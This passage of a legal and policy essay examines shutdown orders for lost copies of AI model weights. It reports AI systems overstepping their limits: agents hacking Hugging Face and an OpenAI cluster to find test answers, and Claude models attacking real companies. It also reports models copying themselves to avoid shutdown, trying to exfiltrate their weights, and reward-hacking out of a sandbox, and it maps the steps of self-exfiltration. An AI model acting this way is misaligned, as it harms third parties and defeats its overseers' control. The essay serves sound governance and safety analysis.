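As far as anyone has reported, the models ran on computers under OpenAI's control throughout. According to OpenAI, the agents worked on Hugging Face's servers by installing a small script that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The script only carried out commands from agents that OpenAI was running. METR's finding that activity dropped when the runs ended also fits this account, because an independent copy could have carried on.

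OpenAI's long, specific list of what the agents took includes no model weights. The list is OpenAI's account of its own failure, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the main findings. METR did not examine the part of the incident in which the agents came closest to OpenAI's internal systems, because its investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and OpenAI's network was outside their remit. On 19 July, agents had administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI does not say whether any of these could have helped somebody reach the weights.

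OpenAI treated the weights as something to protect. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. By 28 July it had encrypted the model and closed it to researchers (OpenAI, 2026). It also moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the copies in their old locations, which goes further than an ordinary shutdown.

Every copy involved in the incident was therefore a controlled copy, and a timely shutdown order would have worked on all of them, assuming the testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act did not prevent it. The incident is a good argument for being able to stop models quickly and for knowing which ones are running. It provides no evidence about lost copies, because none were lost.

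OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. OpenAI had already disclosed a few milder cases. In some other tests, for instance, its models had used passwords they found on the public internet to get into accounts on outside services.

### Anthropic's incidents

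OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing partner's set-up had left the connection open. When the models came across real companies, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. One model got into a company's database and kept going after it recognised that the company was real. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before the package registry's security systems removed it. A third realised that its target was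 real and stopped on its own.

Anthropic says explicitly that Claude did not copy its own weights out in any of these cases. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and found the three incidents a day later. The runs had finished long before, so no shutdown could have limited the damage. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

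Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fourth case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. As in the other cases, the harm came from what the model did through its connection to the outside world and did not depend on where its weights were.

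### Leaks and thefts by people

The clearest example of a lost copy is older and did not involve a capable AI. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta did not publish the weights, but researchers could apply for them and were approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in the Verge article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

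A torrent has no central server. Everyone who downloads the file can pass pieces of it on to others, so the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links. In March, for example, it sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the program down. This made the files a little harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had. By then a programmer had also written free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

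In June two U.S. senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risk of a leak. The leak mattered much less after July, when Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. LLaMA was also too weak to do the kind of damage that the kill-switch bills are about. But if it had been dangerous, Meta would have had no better way to get it back. Stopping the first people who shared the file might have worked, but only within perhaps a few hours, and Meta didn't know who they were.

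Two smaller cases show other ways models can get out. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its image models were soon circulating as a torrent. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer that had received the model early. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to its source, but tracing it did not stop the copies. In the example of Alder and its five copies, the licensed customer's copy could leak in the same way and become several lost ones without anyone attacking Alder.

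None of these models was among the most capable of its time, and no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported that a small group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, apparently through a contractor's environment. The group reportedly got only the use of the model, which Anthropic could end by closing the route they had used. Closing it would not have stopped them from using the model if they had taken the weights.

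The lack of known thefts is only modest evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice a theft. If it does, it has reasons to keep quiet, and California's SB 53 often doesn't require it to report the theft.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

To escape its developer's control, a model would have to obtain its weights, move them past the developer's defences, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start the new copy and keep it running. Researchers have tested these steps since 2023, though rarely all of them together. The results depend heavily on which steps the researchers did for the model in advance.

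According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at replicating on their own. They could do parts of the task but could not complete all of it.

Two papers from Fudan University in Shanghai reported a very different result less than two years later. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two models with published weights the tools to run commands on a computer, then asked each model ten times to make a separate working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights succeeded in five attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion in nine. In 2025 the same group tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

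The titles of these papers overstate what the experiments showed. The experiments tested whether a model could find its files, copy them, install the right software and fix errors until the second copy answered questions. This is ordinary system administration, which models have become very good at. The models already had access to their files, so they did not have to steal them or defeat any security. Both models' weights were also already public, so their developers had no control over copies even before the experiments.

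In one version of the test, the models copied themselves to avoid being shut down. An operator who then stopped the original would still have had a copy running on the system, perhaps without knowing it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, taking model weights from where someone has stored them, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. It tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks covering these abilities. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when tested on the hardest version of each family.

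Unlike the Fudan experiments, RepliBench included tasks in which the model had to obtain the weights. Models could take weights from servers with simple protections, which are much weaker than a frontier developer's real defences. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require of new customers, and to set up copies that would survive for long. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving quickly. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute put the success rate of leading models on its self-replication tests at 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025.

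The newest experiment, by Air and colleagues in 2026, also required models to hack into another machine before setting up a working copy there. Once again, only models whose files were already on the starting machine could copy themselves.

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate at installing a copy of Qwen measures how well Claude can break into a test machine and install a large program there. It does not show Claude's chance of escaping, because the researchers supplied Qwen's weights, and Claude's own weights stayed with Anthropic and its partners.

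### What is still missing

As of December 2026, a model that has access to its own weights can copy itself onto a poorly defended machine, but nobody has publicly shown a leading closed model getting its weights out of its developer's storage. The July incident makes that step look more feasible than the laboratory tests did. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, worked together for days and gained administrator control inside two real companies, including one of the world's leading AI developers. They were looking for test answers, but a similar group looking for weights would have had the same access.

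| Step | Closest public evidence | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | RepliBench: models took weights from lightly protected test servers. July 2026: agents controlled an OpenAI research cluster | A model reaching a leading developer's own weights without permission |
| Move them out | July 2026: agents took source code and a 731-megabyte private file from Hugging Face | A transfer of a very large model past its developer's monitoring |
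| Find a computer to run them | Air and colleagues: models broke into test machines | A model taking over the kind of server that the largest models need |
| Start the copy | Fudan University; Air and colleagues | Little, at least for models with published weights |
| Keep it running | RepliBench: models struggled to set up lasting copies | A copy that survives a determined effort to remove it |

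Size makes it harder for the largest models to copy themselves out and run elsewhere. The file for Kimi K3 is about 2,000 times as big as the private file that OpenAI's agents took, and running it requires a specialised server. OpenAI does not report that its agents found one. Developers have also started to make large transfers harder. OpenAI is adding alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. These obstacles are weaker for smaller models and may weaken for large ones as hardware improves.

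It is less clear whether a model would try to copy itself, though researchers have seen attempts in staged tests. In tests that Apollo Research, a British organisation, ran for OpenAI in 2024, the o1 model read fake memos about its coming replacement, and in 2 per cent of cases it tried to copy what it took to be its weights to another server. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), published with the model, reports a few cases in which the model took fictional opportunities to make unauthorised copies of itself. The files in such tests are fake and the scenarios encourage copying, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do it in normal use.

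More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far. Even though escape is not its goal, such a model might copy itself if that would help it with its task, for instance by getting around a limit on its running time.

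Models have not yet managed to take their own weights out of a developer's systems, but a person could. An employee with access to the weights, or an intruder with an employee's password, could copy the file to a rented server. How hard this is depends on the developer's security. If the stolen model is as capable as the ones in these tests, it could then copy itself from machine to machine, because it would already have access to its weights.

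## Why can the law not simply order the developer to stop the copies it has lost?

Suppose the thief has put Alder's stolen model on a rented server, where it is breaking into hospitals' computer systems. Nobody knows where the server is, so the government orders Alder, as the model's developer, to stop every copy. Alder's switch works on the copies it controls, but not on the stolen one.

The argument against such an order has four steps:

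1. An order can change what people do only if they are able to obey it.
2. A developer cannot stop a lost copy.
3. An order to stop a lost copy therefore leaves the copy running.
4. If the government then penalises the developer for disobeying, it is in effect penalising the earlier loss, because nothing the developer does after the order can avoid the penalty.

The second step follows from the meaning of "lost copy", so it is hard to dispute in general. But people can dispute whether a particular copy is lost, and a developer has an obvious motive to claim that it is. The argument also leaves open whether a careless developer should be punished. It shows only that ordering the developer to stop the copy is a bad way to punish it.

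### Lon Fuller on commanding the impossible

The best-known defence of the principle that law cannot require the impossible comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all, such as keeping the rules secret or changing them constantly. One of the eight is requiring things that people cannot do. Fuller illustrated the eight failures with a fictional king, Rex, whose code at one point gives subjects ten seconds to appear before the throne when summoned. Fuller wrote that "to command what cannot be done is not to make law", as quoted in INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, a set of Indian teaching notes.

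Fuller thought of law as a way of governing conduct by rules, and people can't follow a rule that is beyond their powers. He also made a moral argument that ordering a person to do the impossible shows "indifference to his powers of self-determination", and so insults that person as a responsible agent. The Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"* reproduces the passage from the 1969 edition. The moral argument is weak for Alder, since a company has no dignity to insult, but a company is just as unable as a person to follow a rule that is beyond its powers.

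Strict liability is a harder case for Fuller because it makes people liable for a result however careful they were, which can look like demanding the impossible. Fuller accepted it in civil law for defined risky activities, such as blasting with explosives, because it then works like an extra charge on the activity. His main objection was to strict liability in criminal law.

Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, argues that Fuller misdescribed the problem with strict liability. People who incur it could almost always have avoided it by acting differently. Someone whose blasting kills a passer-by, for example, could have used less dynamite. But they had no way to be certain in advance that they would not become liable.

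Gardner's correction limits the argument about lost copies to orders issued after the theft. Alder could have obeyed a standing rule that developers must always be able to stop every copy of their models, either by guarding the weights better or by never training the model. Such a rule would make Alder strictly liable for the escape. But once the weights were stolen, Alder could do nothing to obey an order to stop the lost copies.

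Gardner also explains why civil courts can tolerate some unpredictability for defendants. When one party has wronged another, the loss has to fall on one of them, so protecting the defendant leaves the victim to bear it. That reason would support making Alder compensate the hospitals, but it gives much less support to a fine for disobedience, because the money would go to the government instead of the hospitals.

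### Two legal tests of control

A court applying the argument has to decide which copies the developer can stop. American courts have dealt with a similar question about documents for decades. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a party to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and so must an outsider who receives a subpoena. An early draft of California's SB 1047 used the same three words, in a different order, to define a full shutdown.

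Possession is usually easy to establish, but courts disagree about control. Some hold that a company controls a document held by somebody else only if it has a legal right to obtain it. A federal court in Illinois applied this test in *Robinson v. Moskus* (2020) and cited an earlier decision that expressly rejected practical ability as the standard. Other courts hold that the practical ability to obtain a document is enough. The law firm Sidley describes a 2022 New York case in which the judge explained that this can include documents held by a parent or sister company, even without a formal right to them.

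The Sedona Conference (2024), a legal research institute, reports that the federal appeals courts are split between these tests and variants of them. In 2016 it recommended the legal right test. Berman (2026), in *A "Practical Control" Decision Rejects the "Legal Right" Standard*, prefers the practical ability test and has called for one national definition. It is also unclear which test some courts use. ABA Litigation News (2020), a publication for trial lawyers, lists two of the regional appeals courts, the Fourth and Tenth Circuits, under more than one test.

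The tests need adapting before they can apply to a shutdown. In a lawsuit, a party only has to produce one copy of a document, and Alder could produce its model's weights from its own disks. A shutdown order concerns each copy separately, so one test becomes whether Alder has a right to have that copy stopped, and the other whether it is able to have it stopped. The two tests give different results for Alder's five copies.

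| Copy | Legal right to have it stopped | Practical ability to have it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Site 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner | Yes, under the contract | Yes, while the partner cooperates |
| Licensed customer | No | Perhaps, if the customer depends heavily on Alder |
| Stolen copy | Arguably yes, against a thief Alder can name | No |

It is uncertain whether Alder controls the customer's copy under the practical ability test, because a business relationship can give a company influence that its contract does not. If the customer needs Alder's next model, it may well stop the current one when Alder asks, and a court could then find that Alder controls the copy. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests that it is risky to assume a customer will comply, since the department was a valuable customer and did the opposite of what Anthropic wanted.

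The stolen copy causes a different problem because Alder still owns its trade secrets and could ask a court to make the thief give up the file. On a literal reading, Alder therefore has a legal right to have the copy stopped. A court would probably not read the test that way, because judges developed it for documents that a company can get by asking for them. But defining control only as a legal right would invite the argument that Alder controls a stolen copy.

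Practical ability is therefore a better test for a shutdown order than a bare legal right, because the order can only work on copies that the developer can actually get stopped. The test still needs a limit, or a court could find the developer in breach because it thinks, in hindsight, that a customer would have given way under more pressure. Limiting the duty to copies that the developer can stop itself, or can require someone else to stop under an existing contract, would avoid both problems.

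### Inability as an answer to contempt

Courts also have settled rules for people who fail to obey an order because they can't. A person who disobeys a court order can be held in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make the person obey, typically by fining or jailing them until they do. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience.

The leading case on inability to comply with a court order is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948). Joseph Maggio ran a camera company that went bankrupt in 1942. A bankruptcy official found that he had fraudulently taken some of the company's stock and still had it, and in 1943 ordered him to hand it over. He did not, and about 20 months later a district court ordered him jailed until he did.

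The appeals court upheld the jail order even though its judges believed that Maggio no longer had the goods, writing that they had to "keep a straight face and pretend" that he could comply. The Supreme Court set the judgments aside. It explained that jailing someone for failing to do something they cannot do would turn a measure meant to compel obedience into pure punishment and would recover nothing for the creditors.

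The Court also said that the order should never have been made if the goods were already gone when the bankruptcy trustee, who collects property for the creditors, applied for it. No misconduct by Maggio, "however reprehensible", could justify "a duty impossible of performance", and the proper response to such misconduct was a criminal prosecution. This is very close to the fourth step of the argument about lost copies. On the Court's reasoning, a judge should not order Alder to stop the stolen copy even if Alder lost it through gross carelessness, and any punishment should be for the carelessness.

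Under the ruling, people can't escape an order simply by claiming that they can't obey it. At the hearing that leads to the order, the side seeking it must show by clear and convincing evidence that the person has the property. Once the order is final, the person can't reopen that finding, but can still show at the later contempt hearing that they are unable to comply now. In the second round of Maggio's own case, *In re Luma Camera Service* (1949), the evidence came from Maggio, his wife, two daughters, a son-in-law, a brother and a clergyman.

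The Supreme Court added that proof of past possession gets weaker with time, and faster for some goods than for others. A person probably still has account books that nobody would buy, but may well have sold popular merchandise within weeks. Stolen weights are more like the merchandise. If investigators trace Alder's stolen copy to one server on Monday, they can't assume on Friday that it is still only there.

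In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who claims to be unable to obey a court order must produce evidence of it. The tax authorities had demanded the records of two companies from their president, Rylander, who evaded them for months and did not attend the hearing at which a court ordered him to produce the records. At his contempt hearing, he swore that he did not have the records but refused to answer questions about them, citing the right against self-incrimination. The Court held that his oath was not enough without cross-examination, and that he should have raised the lack of possession before the lower court issued its order.

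The same rules apply in later cases and, in part, to criminal contempt. When a person named Chabot produced none of the records that the tax authorities demanded, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, put the burden of producing evidence on that person. The Justice Department's archived *Criminal Resource Manual* for prosecutors describes good-faith inability to comply as a complete defence to criminal contempt, though the defendant has to demonstrate it.

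If a court told Alder to stop every copy of its model, Alder would therefore have to object at once that one copy had been stolen. It would then need evidence, such as network logs of the theft, records of its search for the host and sworn testimony from its engineers. Proving that it cannot find the copy would be awkward, but Alder would have an easier task than Maggio. It would only need to show that it has no command, account or contract that could stop the copy, not where the copy had gone.

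### When the developer caused its own inability

*Maggio* suggests that a person who cannot now obey a court order has a defense to civil contempt, even if the inability is their own fault. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Rylander*, described the earlier law the same way and thought the majority had weakened it by inferring present possession from past possession.

Lower courts have been less lenient toward people who deliberately made themselves unable to obey. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the jailing of a bankrupt man who had moved millions of dollars into an offshore trust and then said he could not get the money back. The court did not believe that he lacked control of the trust, and added that he could not use an inability he had created himself as a defense.

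Unlike Lawrence, a developer whose weights are stolen gains nothing from the loss and did not arrange it to defeat an order. A developer that published its weights after learning that a shutdown order was coming would look much more like Lawrence, and a court might well reject the defence that it could no longer comply. But the published copies would keep running even if the court jailed the developer's executives. Rejecting the defence can deter other developers from publishing weights to avoid an order, and it can make a person who is lying about their inability tell the truth. The *Maggio* court was wary of using orders for that second purpose and warned against "a questionable experiment in coercion".

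### Penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act

These rules protect people from contempt of court, but the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would mostly work without a court. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the shutdown order. After notice and a hearing, the Secretary may impose a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day on a company found to have violated the section on orders. Other violations, such as not having a working switch, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

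Suppose the Secretary orders Alder to shut its model down, without limiting the order to copies that Alder controls. Alder stops three copies the same day, and the stolen one keeps running. After 30 days the maximum penalty is:

30 days × $20 million = $600 million

By the 26th day, the maximum penalty for a company that barely meets the bill's $500 million revenue threshold would exceed its previous year's revenue from the technology. The penalty would grow at the same rate whether Alder spent the month searching for the thief or did nothing.

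Penalties would keep adding up during an appeal. If Alder used its full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. Penalties over those seven days could reach $140 million. Alder could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill does not suspend the order in the meantime.

The bill contains no defence of inability. Several of its phrases might protect Alder anyway:

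- **"Of such covered entity."** If this phrase limits the required switch to technology that the company runs, an order to use the switch probably has the same limit.
- **"Proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident."** Alder could argue that a demand it can't meet is not proportionate. But the phrase compares the action with the incident, and if a stolen copy is attacking hospitals, almost any action looks proportionate.
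- **"As soon as practicable."** A company might argue that it is never late in doing something that never becomes practicable. But the phrase is attached to the duties to preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that the company has carried out the order. It does not expressly apply to the shutdown.
- **"Degree of culpability" and "good-faith efforts".** The Secretary must consider both when setting the amount, along with whether the company disclosed the violation itself and any other factor "that justice may require". These could reduce the penalty to almost nothing, but they leave the finding of a violation in place.

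Another provision excuses minor violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. It would not help, because Alder can't correct this one.

The culpability factor could also work against Alder. A Secretary who thought Alder had guarded its weights carelessly could set a high penalty for that reason. The penalty would formally be for disobeying the order but really for the theft, and its size would depend on how many days the thief stayed hidden, which has nothing to do with how careless Alder had been.

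Alder also could not truthfully confirm to the Secretary, as its duty would require, that it had stopped every copy. It would have to report partial compliance and hope that the Secretary accepted it. A company that had not yet told anyone about a theft would have a reason to stay silent, since disclosing the stolen copy would also mean admitting that it had not obeyed the order.

A $600 million penalty is unlikely, because a sensible Secretary would not seek it and a court would probably find a way to reject it. If the government instead asked a court to enforce the order, which the bill also allows, Alder could rely on *Maggio* and *Rylander*. But there is no good reason to leave this to the Secretary's judgement, because one sentence limiting orders to copies that the company can stop, or can require others to stop, would solve the problem. SB 1047 used the phrase "controlled by a developer"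 to do this.

### Duties to take reasonable steps

The strongest reply to the impossibility argument is that the law regularly imposes duties about things outside a person's control by requiring effort instead of a result. Parents can't guarantee that a teenager attends school, and employers can't guarantee that no worker gets hurt, but both can have legal duties to take reasonable steps. By the same reasoning, Alder's inability to stop the stolen copy would excuse it only from stopping the copy, and it could still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

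Article 17(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a close parallel. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. If the organisation has made the data public, others may have copied it, and the organisation can't delete their copies. Article 17(2) therefore requires it to take "reasonable steps, including technical measures" to tell others processing the data that the person has asked for its erasure. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

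The House bill requires notice to operators and users only "to the extent practicable." The legal tests of control offer another model. According to ABA Litigation News, some courts' version of the legal right test requires a party that can't obtain its data from someone else to at least disclose who holds it, so the other side can ask the holder directly.

A similar duty for lost copies could require a developer to do three kinds of things:

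- **Warn.** The developer would tell the government, and any companies likely to be attacked or used as hosts, that a copy is missing and what it can do. It could add how much memory the model needs, which narrows down the machines that could run it.
- **Identify.** It would hand over its logs, a list of people who had access to the weights and the name of any host it knows of. It could also supply a hash, a short code computed from a file, which lets a host search its disks for an exact match.
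- **Assist.** Its engineers would help investigators to recognise the model's output or understand its weaknesses, and its lawyers would go to court against a host that it could name.

Daily penalties make sense for duties like handing over logs. Alder can hand over its logs on any day, so each further day of delay is a choice, and a fine gives it a reason to stop delaying. The *Maggio* court used an old saying about civil contempt, that the person in jail carries the key in their own pocket. That is true of a developer withholding logs, but not of one ordered to stop a copy held by a thief, because that developer has no way to comply.

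The duty could not require the developer to succeed, and some of the steps would often fail. A hash identifies only an exact copy, so the thief could avoid a match by changing a single weight. The developer could not lawfully break into the thief's server to delete the file, since American law generally forbids unauthorised access to computers, even by victims of theft. A public warning might alert other criminals to the file, so a developer might sometimes do better to warn only the authorities.

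"Reasonable" is also vague, so a developer might send a few emails and claim to have done enough. A law could reduce this risk by setting minimum steps and deadlines, such as handing over access logs within a day. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, warned in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026) that some states will not accept "We don't control the model" as a defence when an AI system causes harm. Her warning is about liability for that harm, and it does not conflict with a narrower duty covering what the developer must do after losing a copy.

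The comparison with data protection is weakest for stolen copies, the case that matters most. Article 17(2) covers data that an organisation made public itself, so it is a better model for released copies. It also relies on the people who receive the notice to cooperate. An organisation that learns of an erasure request may have its own legal duty to erase the data, and most organisations want to obey the law. Product recalls work in a similar way, because the owner of a faulty heater usually wants it fixed. A thief who receives a notice from Alder has no such reason to cooperate, and learns from it that Alder knows about the theft.

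## Should the duty be to prevent escape instead?

The main argument for a prevention duty, a legal duty to keep copies from leaving without permission, is that a developer can obey it. Once a thief has Alder's file, stopping the copy depends on the police, a court or whoever rents the thief a server. Before the theft, Alder chose how many machines held the weights, which employees could read them and how quickly data could leave the building. Alder can obey a rule about those choices. Such a rule also fits the reasoning in *Maggio v. Zeitz*, where the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to punish the original misconduct and not a later failure to do the impossible.

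### How far one surviving copy can spread

A shutdown that misses a single copy may achieve less than it seems to, because copies can multiply. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are running and a shutdown stops all but one. If the number of copies then doubles every week, there will be 8,192 after 13 weeks and 16,384 after 14, which is more than before the shutdown.

If 100 copies had survived instead of one, the total would have passed 10,000 after seven weeks, so stopping the other 99 delays the recovery by only seven weeks.

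The calculation assumes that the copies can get new hardware every time they double. Storing more copies takes only disks, but running them takes accelerators. At eight accelerators per copy, as on the server AMD tested for Kimi K3, 16,384 copies would need about 131,000 accelerators, half of them acquired in the last week. A thief would probably be unable to rent or hack that many unnoticed. A model with 27 billion weights, which can run on one accelerator, would still need about 16,000. Defenders would also be removing copies, and if they removed more than half in each doubling period, the total would shrink.

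Growth would therefore probably slow down long before the fourteenth week, and nobody has seen comparable growth outside a laboratory. But the case for prevention doesn't depend on there being 10,000 copies, because a single copy can attack a hospital. A thief can also keep the file on a disk, without any accelerators, until people stop looking for it.

### Five ways to write the duty

The strictest version of this duty is a ban on any escape. Alder breaks the law as soon as the thief has the file, and no court has to judge how good Alder's security was. The ban also lets the developer, which knows its own systems best, choose its precautions. But it treats careful and careless developers alike, and it gives them a reason to hide a theft, because reporting one means confessing to the offence.

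A duty of reasonable care would require Alder to do what a sensible developer would have done in its position. Alder would be in breach if it had let every engineer download the weights to a laptop, and probably not if the thief had used a flaw that nobody knew about. The standard rises as attackers improve, without new legislation, but Alder may learn only in court whether it did enough.

A fixed security level replaces that judgement with a list or a test. Under such a rule, Alder could keep weights only at sites that can withstand a specified kind of attacker. Alder would know in advance what to do, and an inspector could find a violation before anyone steals the weights. But lists go out of date quickly, and a company that meets every listed requirement has little reason to fix a weakness the list leaves out.

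A permission duty forbids a developer to train or run a model until the developer has shown that it can contain the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes something close to this. Developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI because each new level of capability brings surprises.

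The same problem affects the regulator, since nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. A regulator could only ask whether the security is adequate for the worst plausible result, and ask again as training continues. Waiting until release would be simpler but would not cover the months before release when the weights already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

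Duties that apply after a loss, such as warning the authorities and handing over logs, do not prevent the first escape. They belong in the same law because a developer must report a theft quickly for anyone to catch the thief before the file spreads.

Applied to Alder's five copies, the duties work out like this:

| Duty | Sites 1 and 2 | Cloud partner's copy | Licensed customer's copy | Stolen copy |
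|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any escape | No breach while the copies stay put | Alder is liable if a thief takes it from the partner | Alder is liable if the customer leaks it | Breach, however careful Alder was |
| Reasonable care | Alder must protect both sites sensibly | Alder must choose and check its partner | Alder must vet the customer and put security terms in the licence | Breach only if Alder's precautions fell short |
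| Fixed security level | Both sites must meet the level | The partner must meet it, if the rule follows the weights | The customer must meet it, if the rule follows the weights | Breach only if a site that Alder answers for was below the level |
| Permission | No training or running before Alder shows containment | No hosting before the evidence covers the partner | No delivery before the evidence covers the customer | No effect now; Alder might never have got permission |
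| Duties after a loss | None | None, unless it leaks | None, unless it leaks | Alder must report the theft and help with the search |

Both the partner and the customer hold the complete weights, and a theft from either is as bad as one from Alder. So whether the rule binds only the developer or everyone who holds the weights may matter as much as the choice among the five duties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, takes the wider approach. It proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control.

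### Rules that already require some prevention

Before training a covered model, developers would have been required by SB 1047 to have cybersecurity protections "appropriate in light of the risks", including risks from "advanced persistent threats". Security specialists use that term for skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for a state, who spend months getting into a network. The word "reasonable" in the final text made this a duty of reasonable care, and the bill prescribed no particular method.

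Like the shutdown duty, the clause covered only copies "controlled by the developer". Alder would therefore have had no clear duty to make its licensed customer guard the weights, and the customer would normally have had no duty to guard them either.

The state laws that did pass require less. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the security plans required by California's SB 53 must cover threats from insiders as well as outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same high threshold as California's law for reporting a theft of weights, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

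The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them adequately, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to do so. Companies that choose to sign the code must define a "Security Goal", in which they state which attackers their protections should withstand. These must include outside criminals and insiders.

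An appendix then lists measures for unreleased weights. The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores them, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to a device the developer doesn't manage. The developer encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, so the Code falls somewhere between a fixed level and reasonable care. The register would also help with a shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint because its list of workloads was incomplete.

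The Code counts AI models among the insiders who might steal the weights. Its measures against theft include sandboxes, limits on how much data can leave through any interface to the weights, and fewer people with direct access. It defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This definition covers a model that copies its weights from a machine it had permission to use, a case that SB 1047's final text left unclear. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not it hurt anyone.

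A signatory's security duty for a model ends when the signatory securely deletes the weights or when they become available for public download. The Code does not specify who must publish them, so a leak like LLaMA's would presumably also end the duty. A model is exempt from the start if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Because Kimi K3 is public, a company has no security duty under the Code for a model less capable than Kimi K3.

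The Code fits Alder's licensed customer less well. Alder's duty would continue, because licensing a model to one customer does not publish it. But the listed measures are mostly designed for a developer that runs the machines or can inspect them. Alder would have to secure the customer's copy through the licence and rely on the customer to comply.

U.S. senators were debating a federal duty of care in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Blocking a model's release would not stop a thief who had copied it during training from using it, so the duty's effect on theft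 would depend largely on whether "reasonable steps" included guarding the weights.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It suggests combining five approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The AI Security Institute, which would supply much of the expertise, says it is not seeking to impose requirements and wants to develop best practice with the industry first.

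### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear material

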